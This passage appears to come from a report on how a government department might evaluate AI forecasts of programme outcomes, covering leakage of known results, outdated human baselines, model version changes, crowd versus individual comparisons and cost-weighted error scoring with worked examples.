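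The bail study avoided a related problem by assuming that arrested people didn't know whether the judge had seen a recommendation, so the AI could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision. The department could likewise keep forecasts from the staff who run the programmes. It could also draw lots to decide which forecasts its managers may open, and use only the sealed ones to measure accuracy. Comparing schemes whose forecasts were opened with those whose forecasts stayed sealed would show whether the warnings help. If a forecast warns of danger to people, the department should open it and leave that scheme out of everyone's accuracy scores.

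#### Someone already knows the answer

Past programmes are convenient test questions because their results are already available, but an LLM may have already read those results, a problem known as leakage. Telling it to ignore them doesn't work. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that LLMs can't reliably judge which of their knowledge dates from before a given day.

Limiting a web search to earlier dates doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a date-limited search that returned an article about the US Electoral College. The article was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021, so its appearance in the results was a clue to what happened after the cutoff date.

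The choice of questions can reveal the answers. After a company shuts down, journalists write less about it, so questions generated from later news rarely mention it. A forecaster could infer that any company in the questions probably survived. Similarly, a list of past programmes taken from published evaluations may leave out those that the department cancelled early.

The best remedy is to score only forecasts of results that don't exist yet, and to use past programmes just for practice. The rule has to cover officials too, because staff who run a programme may have seen its early figures. They should either share those figures with every forecaster or not forecast that programme.

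#### The human baseline goes out of date

The dispute over ForecastBench arose partly because its superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024. The department can avoid this problem by having both officials and the AI answer every new round of questions. It should also ask which AI tools the "unaided" officials now use at work.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of AI assistance. The experts said that baselines shifted as AI tools spread into everyday work, and that in some trials it was hard to keep the comparison group from using AI. If most officials already use an AI tool, a comparison group without it would need supervision, and the comparison would show only what AI has added so far.

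#### The supplier replaces the model

The department may learn little about a replacement model from a trial of its predecessor. Paskov and colleagues list fixed model versions among the experts' remedies. The department should record the version, prompt, search tools and settings used in the trial. Its contract should let it keep the tested version long enough to test the next one.

Testing a new version of the model on the old questions isn't enough, because it may have learned the answers. The old and new versions should both forecast the same new programmes until there are enough results to compare. This may not take many more questions, since two versions of a model often give similar forecasts. If the standard deviation of their score differences is 0.08, then by the formula 126 questions are enough to detect an average difference of 0.02.

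#### Crowds compete with individuals

The claim that amateurs beat intelligence analysts by 30% rested partly on a better method of combining the amateurs' forecasts. The department should therefore compare one official with one AI system, and the average of three officials' forecasts with the average of three AI forecasts. It should choose the averaging method before seeing any results.

Picking the best human answer afterwards is also unfair, because a department can't know in advance whose forecast will turn out best. At least two experts attempted each task in *TasteVal*, and the best attempt became the human baseline. That is a reasonable way to find the best result experts can reach, but it includes luck. If two equally skilled people's scores vary randomly around the same average and follow a normal distribution, the higher score will be 0.56 standard deviations above that average,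 on average.

The department can choose people by their past record. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that forecasters who did well on one study tended to do well on others. If the department picks its three best forecasters in the first year and scores them on new questions in the second, it can fairly compare the AI with them too.

### Weighing errors by their cost

Average accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad. In practice, funding a scheme that doesn't work wastes its budget, while rejecting one that would have worked loses all the good it would have done. The department should therefore choose the adviser with the lowest cost of errors:

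Cost of errors = (bad schemes funded × cost of each) + (good schemes rejected × cost of each)

Suppose the department has 100 schemes with known results, perhaps because it ran them all as trials. The three kinds of adviser that met its minimum requirements made these mistakes:

| Adviser | Bad schemes funded | Good schemes rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 4 | 14 | 82% |
| Assisted officials | 10 | 9 | 81% |
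| Officials alone | 16 | 6 | 78% |

The AI is the most accurate. But suppose approving a bad scheme wastes £1 million and rejecting a good one costs the public £3 million in lost benefits. The AI's mistakes then cost (4 × £1 million) + (14 × £3 million) = £46 million, compared with £37 million for assisted officials and £34 million for unassisted officials, which reverses the ranking.

The best choice depends on how many times worse it is to reject a good scheme than to fund a bad one. The AI alone is best if this ratio is below 1.2, assisted officials are best if it is between 1.2 and 2, and officials alone are best if it is above 2. The minister should set the ratio before the results arrive, since anyone who has seen them can choose a ratio that favours the option they prefer. If nobody can agree on one figure, the department can publish the ranges and let readers apply their own.

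Before rejecting the AI, the department should check whether it is a poor forecaster or just a cautious one. The AI may have recommended only schemes to which it gave at least a 50% chance of success. With these costs, that threshold is too high. If p is the chance that a scheme works, funding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × £1 million and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × £3 million. Funding is cheaper whenever:

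p > 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%

Suppose the department applies the 25% threshold to the same forecasts, and the AI now funds 13 bad schemes and rejects 5 good ones. It still makes 18 mistakes, but they cost 13 + (5 × 3) = £28 million, less than anyone else's in the table. Officials and assisted officials should also be able to apply the new threshold to their own forecasts, and their results might improve too.

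This only works if the probabilities are well calibrated, which is one reason to ask forecasters for a probability and not just a recommendation. The department should also test the new threshold on later schemes, because a threshold chosen after seeing the results may have done well partly by luck. A difference of a few mistakes in 100 could also be luck, so the department needs a margin of error for the costs, as it does for the Brier scores. It should then add the cost of producing each kind of advice. If officials' time costs £50,000 more per scheme than running the AI, the difference over 100 schemes is £5 million, which could decide a close comparison.
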